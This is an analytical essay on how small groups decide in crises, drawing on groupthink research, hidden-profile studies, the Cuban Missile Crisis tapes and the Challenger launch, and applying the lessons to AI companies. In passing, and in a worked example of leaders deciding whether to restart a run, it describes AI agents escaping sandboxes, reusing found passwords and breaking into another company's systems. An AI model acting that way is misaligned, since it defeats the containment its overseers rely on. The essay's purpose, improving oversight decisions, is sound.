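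Defenders of the theory reply that the experiments hardly test it. Rose (2011), in *Diverse Perspectives on the Groupthink Theory*, notes that a typical experiment puts students together for 20 to 40 minutes, and that there is no agreed way to measure most of the model's 24 variables. Marlene Turner and colleagues tried to run a better test in 1992. They gave some teams a group identity by labelling them and having members discuss their similarities, and told some that training classes would watch a video of them if they did poorly. Teams with both the identity and the threat made poor decisions, as Janis would have expected, but did better if they had an excuse for failure ready. Teams with neither did just as badly as those with both, which is a problem for the theory.

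Some defenders also say that Janis described a loose process, so researchers need not find every link of the chain. Janis himself wrote in 1982 that a few pronounced symptoms could cause the harm even if others were absent. But by 1989 he insisted that practically all of them had to be present, along with the conditions and the defects. The looser version is easier to reconcile with the evidence, but Aldag and Fuller reasonably ask what would then distinguish a groupthink meeting from any other. Esser thought in 1998 that it was too early to judge Janis's theory, and Park's later results have not strengthened his case.

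Janis's claims about leaders, insulation and procedure are worth keeping, though the support for the claim about insulation comes mostly from the historical cases. People also do stay silent because they think they are alone in their doubts, as psychologists had documented decades before Janis. The ideas that closeness is the root cause and that the eight symptoms form a single syndrome should be dropped. Even Aldag thinks Janis's advice can help in very stressful decisions, particularly when a group is new.

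OpenAI's board in November 2023 shows why the parts of Janis's groupthink model should be considered separately. The board was insulated and unprepared for a staff revolt, as in the model, but the directors' distrust of Altman explains their secrecy whether or not they were especially fond of one another. Insulation can deprive a group of information regardless of why the group is insulated.

### Facts that stay with one person

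A group has an advantage over its best member only if its members know different things. A hidden profile is a problem whose best answer becomes clear only when group members share facts that each of them alone knows. *Process gains in group decision making* says that groups could outperform individuals on such problems. In practice, groups tend not to use this advantage.

In a 1985 study, Garold Stasser and William Titus asked groups of four students to choose among three invented candidates for student president, one of whom had more good qualities than the others. When every member read the full descriptions, 83% of groups chose the best candidate. In other groups, every member read about the best candidate's faults but only some of that candidate's good qualities. Only 18% of these groups chose the best candidate, even though their members had all the facts between them. Members mostly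 discussed information they all had, and discussion tended to confirm the preferences they had arrived with.

Li Lu, Connie Yuan and Poppy McLeod combined 65 such studies, covering 3,189 groups, in a 2012 meta-analysis. Groups mentioned far more of the facts that everyone had than of the facts that only one member had, a gap of two standard deviations. Groups with a hidden profile were eight times less likely to find the best answer than groups whose members all had full information. Groups that brought up more of the privately held facts tended to make better decisions. Whether people met in person or communicated through computers made no difference, so holding a crisis meeting by video call probably doesn't cause these failures.

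Part of the explanation needs no psychology beyond chance. Stasser and Titus later proposed a simple model in which each person who knows a fact has some probability *d* of mentioning it. If *n* people know the fact, the probability that it comes up at all is

1 − (1 − *d*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

If each person has a 30% chance of mentioning a fact they know, a fact that three people know has a 66% chance of coming up, and a fact that only one knows has a 30% chance. The model produces this gap without assuming that anyone is afraid, loyal or biased.

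Groups tend to stay with the option that most members preferred beforehand, which *Quality of group decisions by board members* attributes to confirmation bias. Tobias Greitemeyer and Stefan Schulz-Hardt (2003) found that people who had formed a preference on partial information often kept it even after they received all the facts, so sharing facts with the group is necessary but may not be enough.

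These experiments give little evidence about how often real groups face hidden profiles, because the researchers build each problem so that the private facts point one way and the shared facts another. In a real company, the private facts may cancel out or support what everyone already thinks. Group members are also more likely to mention a serious private fact than a detail about a fictional student politician.

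In July 2026, OpenAI decided to resume its hacking tests when the leaders in charge did not know about the agents' message board. This is close to a hidden profile, but strictly, a hidden profile requires the people with the facts to take part in the discussion, and no published account shows that the on-call responders did. If they were absent, the remedy was to invite them or ask them, since the leaders could not have shared facts that none of them knew.

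### Three leaders and a restart

Suppose an AI company has halted a test run because the agents in it escaped from their sandbox. The heads of security, research and infrastructure meet to decide whether to restart it. They all know the same two facts in favour, and each also knows one fact against that the others don't. They will see that there are more facts against restarting than in favour only if all three share what they know.

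| Fact | Favours | Who knows it |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers have closed the escape route | Restarting | All three |
| The repaired sandbox has passed its checks | Restarting | All three |
| A password that the agents found still works on another server | Staying halted | Head of security |
| An earlier copy of the model escaped by a different route | Staying halted | Head of research |
| The new monitoring tool does not cover this run yet | Staying halted | Head of infrastructure |

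If every fact carries equal weight, each leader enters the meeting with two reasons to restart and one against. A vote at that point goes 3–0 for restarting, and each leaves thinking the others had no doubts. If they pool what they know, they find three reasons against and only two in favour, so the run stays halted even though nobody has changed their mind about what any fact means.

Sharing only some of the private facts may not be enough. Suppose only the head of security speaks up. The other two, who each have an objection of their own, now count two reasons on each side, while the head of security still counts two reasons for restarting and one against. If the group restarts unless a majority sees more reasons against than for, the run stays halted only if all three private facts are shared. If each fact independently has a 30% chance of being shared, that happens less than 3% of the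 time (0.3<sup>3</sup> = 0.027).

The outcome changes a great deal if the group restarts the run only when a majority sees more reasons to restart than not to. Sharing one private fact is then enough to prevent a restart, because it leaves two of the three leaders undecided, and the chance that at least one is shared is about 66%. The leaders share no more than before, so the difference comes entirely from the run staying halted after a tie.

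The person in charge could also ask each leader for something the others might not know. If this raised the chance of a leader mentioning a private fact from 30% to 80%, all three facts would come out about half the time, even under the looser rule.

In practice, some facts matter more than others. A working stolen password might settle the question by itself, and a head of security who realised that would surely mention it. The danger is greatest when each fact known to only one person seems too minor to justify delaying everyone, as the early signs at OpenAI did.

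### When leaders already lean the same way

Discussion can also lead a group to a more extreme decision than its members favored beforehand. In 1961 James Stoner asked people to advise characters in invented dilemmas, such as an engineer choosing between a secure job and a better-paid one at a new company that might fail. Each person gave the lowest odds of success at which the character should take the risk. After discussion, groups usually accepted worse odds than their members had on average beforehand.

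Group discussion generally strengthens whatever tendency the members already share, a pattern called group polarization. Psychologists first noticed groups becoming more willing to take risks, which they called the risky shift, and later found dilemmas in which groups became more cautious. Serge Moscovici and Marisa Zavalloni found polarization in attitudes as well. French students who already viewed President de Gaulle favourably did so more strongly after discussing him, and their unfavourable view of Americans also grew stronger. For choices about risk, *A meta-analysis of whether groups make more risky or more cautious decisions* combined 126 results from 33 articles and found an overall tendency towards risk, although it describes five decades of findings as mixed.

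One cause is the exchange of arguments. Suppose three leaders each know three reasons to restart a run and one reason to wait, all of them different. If they share everything, each hears six new reasons to restart but only two to wait. The other main cause is comparison. People who want to hold the view that the group admires move further towards it once they see where the others stand. Raven (1998), in *Groupthink, Bay of Pigs, and Watergate Reconsidered*, suggested that something similar, a "runaway norm", occurred among the advisers of both Kennedy and Nixon.

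A group can be right to become more confident after a discussion. Suppose three leaders start from even odds that a repair has worked, and each arrives at 70% using separate evidence. Combining their evidence multiplies the odds, (7/3)<sup>3</sup> ≈ 12.7, which makes the probability about 93%. If all three relied on the same test report, it should stay at 70%. *Making better decisions in groups* makes the general point that pooling helps less when people's errors are correlated, either because they had similar experience or because they have influenced one another. Before taking comfort in agreement, leaders should ask how many independent sources it rests on.

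Discussion would tend to push a group of AI executives further in the direction they already lean. In 1989 Glen Whyte combined this effect, known as polarization, with the finding that people often gamble to avoid a certain loss. Stopping a model brings an immediate and fairly certain loss of time or revenue, while continuing may bring no loss. Executives who see the choice this way will tend to favour continuing, and discussion should make them favour it more strongly. Executives who have just seen a model break into another company's systems may see continuing as the greater loss, and talk one another into a wider shutdown than any of them first intended. Most of the experiments used imaginary dilemmas, so the predicted direction of these shifts is more reliable than any estimate of their size.

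Polarization can also divide a company. In 1970 David Myers and George Bishop grouped American high school students by their level of racial prejudice and had them discuss racial issues. The gap between the more and less prejudiced groups widened. Something similar could happen at Anthropic and OpenAI over the safety of their unreleased models. If worried staff talk mainly to one another, and executives do the same, each side could become surer of its views without learning anything from the other. Any claim that this has happened would be a guess, since differences in what the two groups know and stand to lose could produce the same gap.

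## What the Cuban Missile Crisis recordings show about deciding in a small group

Researchers almost never get to hear leaders deciding in a real emergency. The main exception is the Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962, because President Kennedy secretly recorded many of his meetings. Janis admired how Kennedy's advisers worked, but he wrote before anyone could hear the tapes, which are less flattering. The advisers argued freely, but they let one of the worst dangers of their plan drop out of the discussion, and Kennedy settled the crisis with a concession that he hid from many of them.

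The crisis began when an American U-2 spy plane photographed Soviet missile sites in Cuba on 14 October. On 16 October Kennedy called in about fifteen advisers, who became known as the ExComm (Executive Committee of the National Security Council) and debated in secret for six days. On 22 October he revealed the missiles on television and announced a "quarantine", a naval blockade to keep out further weapons. Soviet ships with suspect cargo did not challenge it, but work on the missile sites continued. On 26 October the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, privately hinted that he would remove the missiles if the United States promised not to invade Cuba. The next day he publicly demanded that the Americans also remove their Jupiter missiles from Turkey. That same day, a missile shot down a U-2 over Cuba and killed its pilot. Kennedy publicly accepted the first offer and secretly promised to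 remove the Jupiters. On 28 October Khrushchev agreed to remove the missiles from Cuba.

### What the memoirs got wrong

For years, most people knew these meetings through *Thirteen Days*, a 1969 memoir by Robert Kennedy, the president's brother and attorney general. In it the advisers debate as equals, and Robert Kennedy argues for restraint. Janis likewise concluded that the group had stayed open to dissent, compared its options systematically and set rank aside. He relied on memoirs and interviews, because the public did not learn until 1973 that President Kennedy had taped anyone.

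In *The Cuban Missile Crisis 45 Years Later*, Sheldon Stern recalls that when he was historian at the Kennedy Library, he was the first outsider allowed to hear all of the ExComm tapes, which run to more than 22 hours. The government released them between 1983 and 1997. In History News Network's *Capturing History as it Really Happened in October 1962 (Part 1)*, he confirms part of Janis's description. The meetings were nearly always calm, people spoke without regard for rank, and some disagreed with the president almost rudely. But he concludes that nobody should still treat *Thirteen Days* as a reliable account of the meetings.

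Robert Kennedy wrote that he had suggested the reply that ended the crisis, which was to accept Khrushchev's first offer and ignore the second. Welch and Blight (1987), in *The Eleventh Hour of the Cuban Missile Crisis*, found from the transcript that at least two other people had raised the idea before he did. Llewellyn Thompson, a former ambassador to Moscow, talked the president into it. But Robert Kennedy did not entirely invent his role in the crisis. When George Ball of the State Department compared a surprise air strike to Pearl Harbor on 18 October, Robert Kennedy replied that Ball had "a hell of a good point", according to the transcript in *The Presidential Recordings* (Naftali and Zelikow, 2001).

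In *Reconsidering the Perilous Cuban Missile Crisis 50 Years Later*, the historian Barton Bernstein argues that even the real discussions were poor. He says the group never worked out why the Soviets had sent the missiles, made almost no effort to see the situation as Khrushchev did, and too easily dismissed the idea of trying secret diplomacy first.

Some of this criticism is too harsh. On the first day Kennedy guessed that the Soviets were unhappy with their long-range missiles and wanted some closer to the United States. On 18 October he asked his advisers to imagine the roles reversed, with Khrushchev warning the Americans against putting missiles in Turkey and then bombing the missiles when they did. The group also had a reason not to approach Khrushchev first. John McCone, the head of the CIA, feared the United States would get locked into negotiations while the Soviets finished the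 missile sites.

Bernstein's claim about Cuba is better supported. He finds no one in the ExComm who suggested that Khrushchev might be trying to protect the island from an American attack, even though the United States had backed an invasion the year before and some of the advisers knew about the sabotage raids that followed. *The Application of the Theory of Groupthink to the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Qureshi, 2026) argues that the group wrongly assumed the missiles were part of a plan against West Berlin. Bernstein considers the Berlin motive possible but poorly supported. Whichever view is right, the group could have overlooked the defense of Cuba without anyone silencing a dissenter, because people who all share an assumption can talk freely without ever discussing it.

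### How the blockade came to look acceptable

In *Avoiding catastrophe* (2011), the sociologist David Gibson asks how the group came to accept the blockade when every option looked bad and an hour of discussion usually made it look worse. He argues that the blockade became acceptable only because the group stopped talking about its most dangerous possible consequence.

A blockade could stop more missiles from reaching Cuba, but Soviet crews would go on preparing the ones already there for launch. If the blockade failed to get those missiles removed, the United States might still have to attack them, after they had become ready to fire. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, had said on the first day that any air strike must come before the missiles were operational, because otherwise some might be launched at American cities.

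Gibson developed the argument in his book *Talk at the Brink* (2012), which examines about five hours of tape on three decisions. *Book review* (Steyer and Laroche, 2013) explains that he treats each option as a story about the future in which one side acts, the other responds, and the first acts again. Nobody has firsthand knowledge of the future, so people judge the story by whether each step seems to follow from the one before. Adding a single step can change the ending.

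The rules of ordinary conversation then affect which steps get added. People mostly take turns, and each speaker is expected to say something relevant to what was just said. So a danger stays in the story only if the next speaker takes it up. If that speaker responds to something else, returning to the danger becomes awkward, and after a few more turns it has dropped out of the story. Gibson calls this "suppression", but it need not be deliberate. It includes leaving a danger out, holding back from mentioning it, wording it vaguely, interrupting the person who raises it and failing to respond. A danger that goes unmentioned may come to seem less likely, and people tend to justify a decision by what was said before they made it.

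An exchange in the transcript of 18 October fits this description. Ball warned that a blockade without an ultimatum would be a "slow agony", because the public would not wait quietly while the Soviets made the missiles operational. In the same turn he added that a declaration of war might influence the Soviet Union, and said he believed this was Thompson's view. Thompson replied to this second point, agreeing and starting to work out how to word such a declaration. McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, also took up the wording and added that the United States would end up invading in any case, which Thompson thought likely too. Nobody asked what an invasion would be like once the missiles were ready. Alexis Johnson of the State Department then suggested that a blockade might bring down Fidel Castro, the Cuban leader.

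Ball himself changed the subject after his warning. He had also framed the danger as a problem of public opinion, which made the military side easier to miss. No one had disputed the warning or hidden anything.

The danger may not have disappeared as completely as Gibson's argument requires. JFK: The Last Speech's *Appendix Minutes of NSC 505th Meeting* (2026) records Kennedy pointing out on 20 October that more missiles would become operational during a blockade. But McNamara's list of the blockade's disadvantages, in the same minutes, includes the long time it would take, political trouble at home and an appearance of American weakness, and leaves out this danger.

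Much is also missing from the tapes. On the afternoon of 19 October, at a session Kennedy did not attend, McNamara and others said a strike might still work after a blockade, though General Maxwell Taylor, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted it. Roswell Gilpatric, McNamara's deputy, recalled in WGBH's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age* that the two of them had developed the blockade idea over lunch, taking the American and Soviet sides in an improvised war game. They may have considered dangers at that lunch that nobody repeated on tape.

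The situation had also changed by 19 October, when the CIA reported that two of the missile sites were already operational. From then on, an immediate air strike carried some of the same danger as a later one, so the advisers had a defensible reason to stop treating that danger as a problem specific to the blockade. At most, the evidence shows that people at the top knew about the danger, mentioned it occasionally and never worked out what they would do about it.

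Gibson thinks the selective talk helped, because a group that kept every danger in view might have found no option it could bear to choose. He even suggests that what people would normally consider sloppy thinking may be indispensable in the worst situations. Steyer and Laroche agree that dropping some stories let the group remain able to act.

This depends too much on how things turned out. Turn-taking does not favour the safer option. If the group had happened to stop discussing the risks of bombing, it would have found bombing easier to accept. An AI company could make the same mistake of losing sight of a risk when it decides to contain a model. Shutting down its own machines does nothing about a copy that has already left them, much as the blockade did nothing about the missiles already in Cuba. Writing the danger down next to the option would at least keep it on record after the conversation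 moves on.

### How Kennedy used his advisers

Kennedy stayed away from some of his advisers' discussions partly because cancelling his trips would have alerted the press that something was wrong. He campaigned in Connecticut on 17 October and left for Illinois on 19 October. Admirers of his method often say that his absence let the advisers speak more freely. They may well be right, but nobody can properly compare the discussions with and without him, because he wasn't there to record the ones he missed.

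The time Kennedy took probably mattered more. If he had had to choose on the first day, he might well have chosen an air strike. After the first meeting, the Pentagon studied a quick strike, possibly followed by an invasion, according to Naftali and Zelikow in *Meeting on the Cuban Missile Crisis on 16 October 1962*. Two days later Kennedy was still sketching a timetable in which he would announce the missiles on Friday and bomb them on Saturday. That morning, after new photographs came in, Taylor remarked on "how our minds have changed on this in 24 hours". McNamara complained that the group had no well-developed plan for any course of action, and proposed splitting it in two so that each half could work one out in detail. Janis later recommended much the same thing.

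Once the blockade was in place, Kennedy's advisers made one decision almost by accident. On 25 October they considered whether to stop two ships, a Soviet tanker and an East German passenger liner, but had trouble deciding because they had never agreed on how stopping ships would get the missiles out. *Turn-Taking and Geopolitics in the Making of Decisions* (Gibson, 2012) attributes the choice to let the tanker through less to caution than to indecision, which could not last because the ship kept moving while the group kept finding reasons to wait. Earlier writers had seen the choice as deliberate restraint. OpenAI's on-call staff also let the default stand in June 2026, though in Kennedy's case the default happened to be the less dangerous course.

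By 27 October Kennedy was at odds with most of the ExComm. He thought that Khrushchev would insist on the removal of the American Jupiter missiles from Turkey, and that the United States should be ready to agree. He said that the missiles were obsolete and that most people would think the exchange reasonable. If the United States refused and a war spread to Europe, he argued, its allies would blame it. His advisers answered that the trade would look like selling out Turkey and would damage NATO. Kennedy was also reluctant to use force. The group had expected to lose a spy plane and had planned to bomb the anti-aircraft site responsible, but when a plane was shot down, Kennedy held back the reprisal.

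Kennedy and his advisers rarely confronted each other. According to Steyer and Laroche, the advisers described how Khrushchev would accept the first offer, Kennedy described how he would insist on the second, and they then repeated the exchange as if nobody had noticed the contradiction. Gibson argues that the advisers were in effect trying to keep Kennedy from making a decision he was about to make. In the end, Thompson persuaded him that Khrushchev might settle for less, and Kennedy approved the reply his advisers wanted.

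He then arranged a way round it. Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, revealed in 1987 that Kennedy had told him to dictate a statement to Andrew Cordier, a former United Nations official. If Kennedy gave the signal, Cordier was to pass the statement to the UN secretary-general, who would propose the missile trade as his own idea. As far as Rusk knew, only the three of them were aware of the plan, and they never used it. The same evening, Robert Kennedy privately told the Soviet ambassador that the Jupiters would soon be gone. Welch and Blight report that nobody told Taylor or another member, Paul Nitze, about this conversation. By Bernstein's count, about half of Kennedy's top advisers knew of the deal, and Vice President Lyndon Johnson was among those who didn't.

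It is therefore misleading to credit the ExComm as a group with the settlement, since it only ever advised Kennedy. In Margaret Hermann's terms, the decision unit in October 1962 was a predominant leader, who used a group to find out what might go wrong with his options. The discussion on 27 October changed the public reply, probably for the better, because it promised not to invade Cuba but conceded nothing openly on Turkey. But Kennedy had prepared, without asking his advisers, to concede more than most of them wanted.

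The secrecy had practical advantages, since an open trade would have angered Turkey and telling more people would have raised the risk of a leak. But it also led most people to believe for about 25 years that Kennedy had won by refusing to yield. Bernstein wonders whether Johnson would have clung to toughness in Vietnam if he had known about the trade, though nobody can establish that. Adlai Stevenson, the ambassador to the United Nations, had proposed a missile trade early in the crisis, and Qureshi says the White House smeared him as an appeaser. A company that publishes only the parts of a crisis in which it stood firm could mislead its future leaders in the same way.

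Written records may be misleading too. Gibson (2022), in *Minutes of History*, compared secret recordings of four White House meetings, three under Kennedy and one under Nixon, with the minutes and notes taken at the time. The note-takers had to leave things out, which could include signs of disagreement. They also reworded much of the rest and sometimes added words that nobody had spoken. Anyone who later investigates a crisis meeting at an AI company from its minutes alone may therefore think the group was more united than it was.

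### What the group did not know or control

In its discussions, the ExComm overestimated how far the president's orders controlled American forces and how much it knew about what they would face in Cuba. Soviet troops on the island had dozens of short-range nuclear weapons that they could have used against an invasion. American officials learned this only about thirty years later. As late as 1987, Welch and Blight thought it possible that even the large missiles had not yet received their warheads. In October 1962 the United States had moved some 100,000 troops to Florida, and several advisers regarded an invasion as the likely next step.

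Bernstein describes several other dangers that came from people far from the meeting, who were following routines or departing from them. On 27 October a U-2 on an unrelated mission strayed over Siberia, and American fighters armed with nuclear weapons took off to help it. The United States test-launched a long-range missile from California, which Soviet agents might have mistaken for the start of an attack. A Soviet submarine captain apparently came close to firing a nuclear torpedo at American ships. The general in charge of American bombers sent out the order for a high nuclear alert uncoded, so that the Soviets could read it. McNamara learned of this at a conference in 1987.

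Kennedy had anticipated some of the trouble with submarines. According to Pentagon aides' journals quoted by the National Security Archive, he telephoned on 23 October to forbid depth-charge attacks intended to force submarines to the surface. After speaking to McNamara, he relaxed the order to allow charges that only made a noise. The crew inside a submarine may have found it hard to tell the difference. A leader can take care to limit the use of force and still change little for the people on the receiving end.

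*Driving Toward Nuclear War* (2025) traces part of the danger to how military units changed when they moved from peacetime routine to field deployment. Forces already in the field were also hard to stop. The government suspended its sabotage operations against Cuba during the crisis, but one team was already on the island, and on 8 November it blew up a factory while diplomats were still arguing over the removal of Soviet bombers. OpenAI had a milder version of this problem in July 2026, when it locked down its models but missed a checkpoint.

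McNamara eventually concluded that leaders cannot manage such crises and must avoid them. *The Cuban Missile Crisis at 60* (Morgan, 2023) describes a similar shift among historians, from stories of brilliant crisis management to an account of a dangerous draw that the two sides reached through miscalculation, late compromise and good luck.

A good result is weak evidence of a good process when most processes would have produced it. Suppose, with invented figures, that a crisis run by a careful group ends in disaster 10% of the time and one run by a careless group 30% of the time. Someone who knows nothing about a group starts from even odds that it was careful, then learns that its crisis ended well. The odds become

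0.9 / 0.7 ≈ 1.3,

so the probability that the group was careful rises only from 50% to 56%. A disaster would tell the observer more, because it would raise the probability that the group was careless to 75%. On these figures the careful process is well worth having, since it prevents two disasters in three, but one peaceful ending can hardly reveal which process a group used. Researchers need many crises to see the difference.

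### Better discussion and better outcomes

Herek, Janis and Huth made the first serious attempt to test whether defects in decision-making go with worse outcomes. In *Decision Making during International Crises* (1987), they used published histories to check how American presidents had decided in 19 crises after the Second World War, looking for the seven defects that Janis associated with bad decisions. They then compared the number of defects in each case with experts' ratings of how the crisis had affected American interests and the level of international conflict. Crises with more defects tended to have worse outcomes on both measures, with correlations a little above 0.6.

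That is a strong relationship for research of this kind. It would mean that the number of defects accounted for roughly 40% of the variation in outcomes. But with only 19 cases, the 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.6 runs from about 0.2 to about 0.8, so the true correlation could be much weaker.

Welch (1989), in *Crisis Decision Making Reconsidered*, reexamined the missile crisis, the best-documented case in the study. He argued that the researchers had scored it using sources that new evidence showed were incomplete, and he questioned their criteria and their conclusions. Herek, Janis and Huth (1989) defended their assessment in the same issue of the journal, in *Quality of U.S. Decision Making during the Cuban Missile Crisis*.

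Changing the score of one crisis would probably not remove a correlation across 19. But Welch's objection also casts doubt on the other 18 scores, because if histories of the most closely studied crisis of the century left out so much, histories of less famous ones are unlikely to be better. The tapes released since then have strengthened his objection. A strict scorer might now mark the ExComm down for never working out what to do about operational missiles, and perhaps for setting secret diplomacy aside so quickly. The outcome would still count as good, so the crisis would fit the theory less neatly.

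Mark Schafer and Scott Crichlow continued the work in two studies. *Antecedents of groupthink* (1996) examined which conditions came before the errors in the same 19 crises. The five that stood out were a lack of impartial leadership, a lack of methodical procedure, an inflated view of the group, closed minds and pressure to agree. The first two match what Tetlock and the laboratory experiments had found about leaders and procedures.

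For the second study, *The process-outcome connection in foreign policy decision making*, Schafer and Crichlow (2002) coded 31 new cases, all decisions made between 1975 and 1993, and asked 21 foreign policy experts to rate the outcomes. Both the group's structure and how it handled information were related to how well the decision served national interests and to the level of conflict that followed. Features of the situation made very little difference. This helps answer the objection to the earlier study that an easy crisis may both allow a calm discussion and end well, even if the discussion didn't improve the outcome. If that were the whole explanation, the situation should have mattered more.

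More recently, *Decision-Making in U.S. Foreign Policy Crises* (2022) covered every American case in a standard database of international crises. Leaders' traits, the structure of their advisory groups and the political context helped to explain how much violence the United States used, even after the researchers allowed for factors such as the difference in power between the two sides. This suggests that who advises a leader, and how, affects what happens outside the meeting, although using less violence is not the same as deciding well.

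Hindsight affects all of these studies to some degree, as it did Tetlock's, because the people who score the meetings rely on accounts written by people who knew the outcome. Having separate experts rate the outcomes doesn't solve this. In a better test, someone would score the process before the outcome was known, or from recordings with the ending removed, but few governments record their meetings. Better process probably leads to better outcomes on average. The size of the benefit is much less certain, and the correlation of 0.6 is more likely to be too high than too low.

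### Where an AI company differs

Kennedy faced another government, whose leader also wanted to avoid a nuclear war. Khrushchev could interpret a signal, accept a bargain and order his missiles home, and the crisis ended when he did. An AI company that has lost control of a model may have nobody to bargain with. It cannot offer a concession to a software flaw, and an agent that stops when told to may still be able to start again. The lessons about secret channels and leaving the other side a way out therefore don't apply to this kind of incident. They apply better when the company is dealing with a government, a customer or a human attacker. In the dispute over Fable 5, for instance, Anthropic might have done better to ask whether anything besides the jailbreak was worrying officials.

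Kennedy also had settled authority. No adviser could remove him or veto his decision, and nobody in the ExComm doubted that he would make it, so he could listen to a majority, disagree with it and make a private arrangement with the help of a few people. The OpenAI directors who dismissed Sam Altman in 2023 also kept their plan to a small circle, but they needed hundreds of employees to accept the result. A chief executive with firm control of a company is closer to Kennedy's position, at least until a government or a major supplier steps in. If a board or safety committee copies Kennedy's secrecy without having his authority, its decision is unlikely to hold.

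The last difference is how the crisis began. Analysts identified the missiles within about a day of the flight that photographed them, and Kennedy had the pictures the next morning. By the end of the first meeting nobody doubted that there was an emergency, even though McNamara saw the missiles mainly as a domestic political problem and did not think they made the military threat much worse. Kennedy had added to the urgency by publicly warning the Soviets in September that he would not accept such weapons in Cuba. He told the ExComm on 16 October, "Last month I should have said we don't care." The warning made it hard for him to ignore the missiles or to decide that he could live with them.

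When the tapes begin, the people on them already have the evidence, the authority and a shared belief that they must act. An AI company's leaders may never reach that point. OpenAI's leaders did not reach it in the two weeks before the Hugging Face break-in, a period longer than the whole missile crisis.

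## How objections are overruled, and methods that get them heard

The engineers who opposed launching the space shuttle Challenger in January 1986 got further than most people who raise a warning. They spoke directly to officials who could stop the launch. Their own managers backed them, but changed their minds about two hours later. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds into its flight the next morning, and all seven people on board died.

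### The night before the launch

Two solid-fuel boosters from the contractor Morton Thiokol helped lift the shuttle. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints between each booster's segments. On 27 January, Thiokol's engineers in Utah heard that the temperature at the launch site in Florida might drop to 18°F (−8°C) overnight. They feared that cold, stiff rubber would seal the joints too slowly to hold back the burning gas. The engineer Roger Boisjoly later told the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident that using cold O-rings was like trying to push a brick, rather than a sponge, into a crack.

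At about 8:45 p.m. Eastern time, the engineers presented their case on a conference call with NASA managers in Florida and at the Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama, which was responsible for the boosters. Their main evidence came from the coldest launch so far, in January 1985, when the O-rings were at 53°F (12°C). Gas had got past the first seal on both boosters and left black soot. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president for engineering, recommended not launching below 53°F. Joe Kilminster, who ran Thiokol's booster programme, said he could not recommend a launch either.

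NASA's managers challenged the data. Soot had also got past a seal on a launch at 75°F (24°C), so cold was not obviously to blame. Someone asked Boisjoly to quantify his concern, and he said he couldn't. He and a colleague had been trying since October to get more data on how O-rings behave in the cold. George Hardy, a senior engineering manager at Marshall, said he was "appalled" by the recommendation but would not launch against the contractor's advice. At some point that evening, Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters for NASA, argued that Thiokol was inventing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, after 24 flights without one. He said such a rule might delay the next launch until April.

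Kilminster asked for five minutes off the line, and Thiokol took about thirty. Jerald Mason, the most senior executive in the room, said they needed to make a management decision. Arnold Thompson, an engineer, walked up to the managers and sketched the joint for them again, and Boisjoly showed them photographs of the soot. Both gave up when nobody seemed to be listening. Mason then told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers, including Lund, decided to recommend launching. Mason testified that the private discussion had made clear, as the call had not, that O-rings had still sealed in tests after engineers cut large pieces out of them.

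When Thiokol came back on the line, Kilminster read out the new recommendation. A NASA manager, Stanley Reinartz, asked whether anyone disagreed, and no one spoke. The people at NASA did not know what had happened in Utah, because Thiokol had muted its line. Boisjoly testified that nobody had polled him or asked him to help with the final chart.

Managers higher up then heard little or nothing of the objection. Late that night, Mulloy and Reinartz telephoned Arnold Aldrich, the shuttle programme manager, about rough seas where ships were to recover the boosters. They did not mention the O-rings, which Mulloy considered a matter for his own level and thought the earlier call had resolved. Marshall's director heard at 5 a.m. that Thiokol had raised a concern and then recommended launching. He said later that he would have objected if he had known that almost all of Thiokol's engineers opposed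 the launch.

The Presidential Commission concluded that Thiokol's managers had reversed their position to accommodate a major customer. Mason denied that NASA's remarks had much effect on him. Lund, who had changed his position, gave a different explanation.

### From proving it safe to proving it unsafe

Lund testified that Thiokol had always had to defend its claim to be ready to fly. That evening, he said, "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready", and Thiokol could not. He realised only days later that the roles had switched. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission, pointed out that such a proof was impossible. Five of the seals held on the day of the accident, so anyone who had "proved" that they would all fail would have been wrong.

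When evidence is inconclusive, the side with the burden of proof loses. Suppose the evidence puts the chance of disaster at 10%. That shows neither that the launch is safe nor that it will fail, so the shuttle stays on the ground if the people who want to launch must prove safety, and flies if the objectors must prove it will fail. A 10% risk to seven lives would clearly justify waiting for warmer weather, and on an earlier call that day Thiokol had suggested delaying only until noon or the afternoon. By the evening, NASA's managers were hearing a demand for a 53°F limit that would affect every winter launch, which helps to explain why they pushed back so hard.

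The engineers also had better evidence than they used. The argument about temperature turned on two flights, both of which had soot past a seal. When the Presidential Commission looked at all 24 earlier flights, including the undamaged ones, it found that the four coldest launches had all damaged O-rings, compared with three of the 20 warmer ones. If temperature made no difference, the chance that all four of the coldest launches would be among the seven damaged ones is

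C(20, 3) / C(24, 7) = 1,140 / 346,104 ≈ 0.3%.

This comparison slightly overstates the link between cold and damage, because the dividing line was chosen after the accident. It also shows only a correlation, which is far from proof that a seal would fail completely. Still, it would have made it much harder for NASA's managers to say that temperature was not the issue.

The next morning, something similar happened over ice on the launch pad. Rockwell, which built the shuttle's orbiter, told NASA it could not assure a safe launch because nobody had launched in such conditions. NASA's managers did not treat this as an objection to launching. The commission found Rockwell's advice ambiguous, but also thought NASA seemed to be asking a contractor to prove the launch unsafe. The ice did not cause the accident. But anyone who objects should explicitly say "stop", because a manager under pressure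 will take "we can't be sure" as permission to proceed.

Whenever a test result is unclear, an AI company decides whether those who want to continue must prove that it is safe or those who want to stop must prove that it is dangerous. In June 2026, OpenAI's on-call staff advised that an evaluation need not stop. Nobody could have proved then that the agents in it would attack another company. The safety documentation that OpenAI has since proposed for training runs would rightly put the burden of proof on those who want to continue, but a written rule may not keep it there. NASA required contractors to certify in writing that their hardware was ready to fly, yet in one conversation the burden shifted to those who opposed launching.

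### Normalization of deviance or groupthink?

For about ten years, social scientists mostly explained the decision to launch Challenger as groupthink, according to Discover's *Looking Back at the Challenger Disaster*. They pointed out that NASA was overconfident because it had never lost a crew in flight, and that it could dismiss the engineers who objected as outsiders because they worked for another firm. In 1996, the sociologist Diane Vaughan published a study of the decision that drew on an archive of more than 122,000 pages of NASA documents. In *Theorizing disaster* (2004), Vaughan recalls that she had expected to find managers breaking safety rules to meet a schedule, but found that they had followed the rules.

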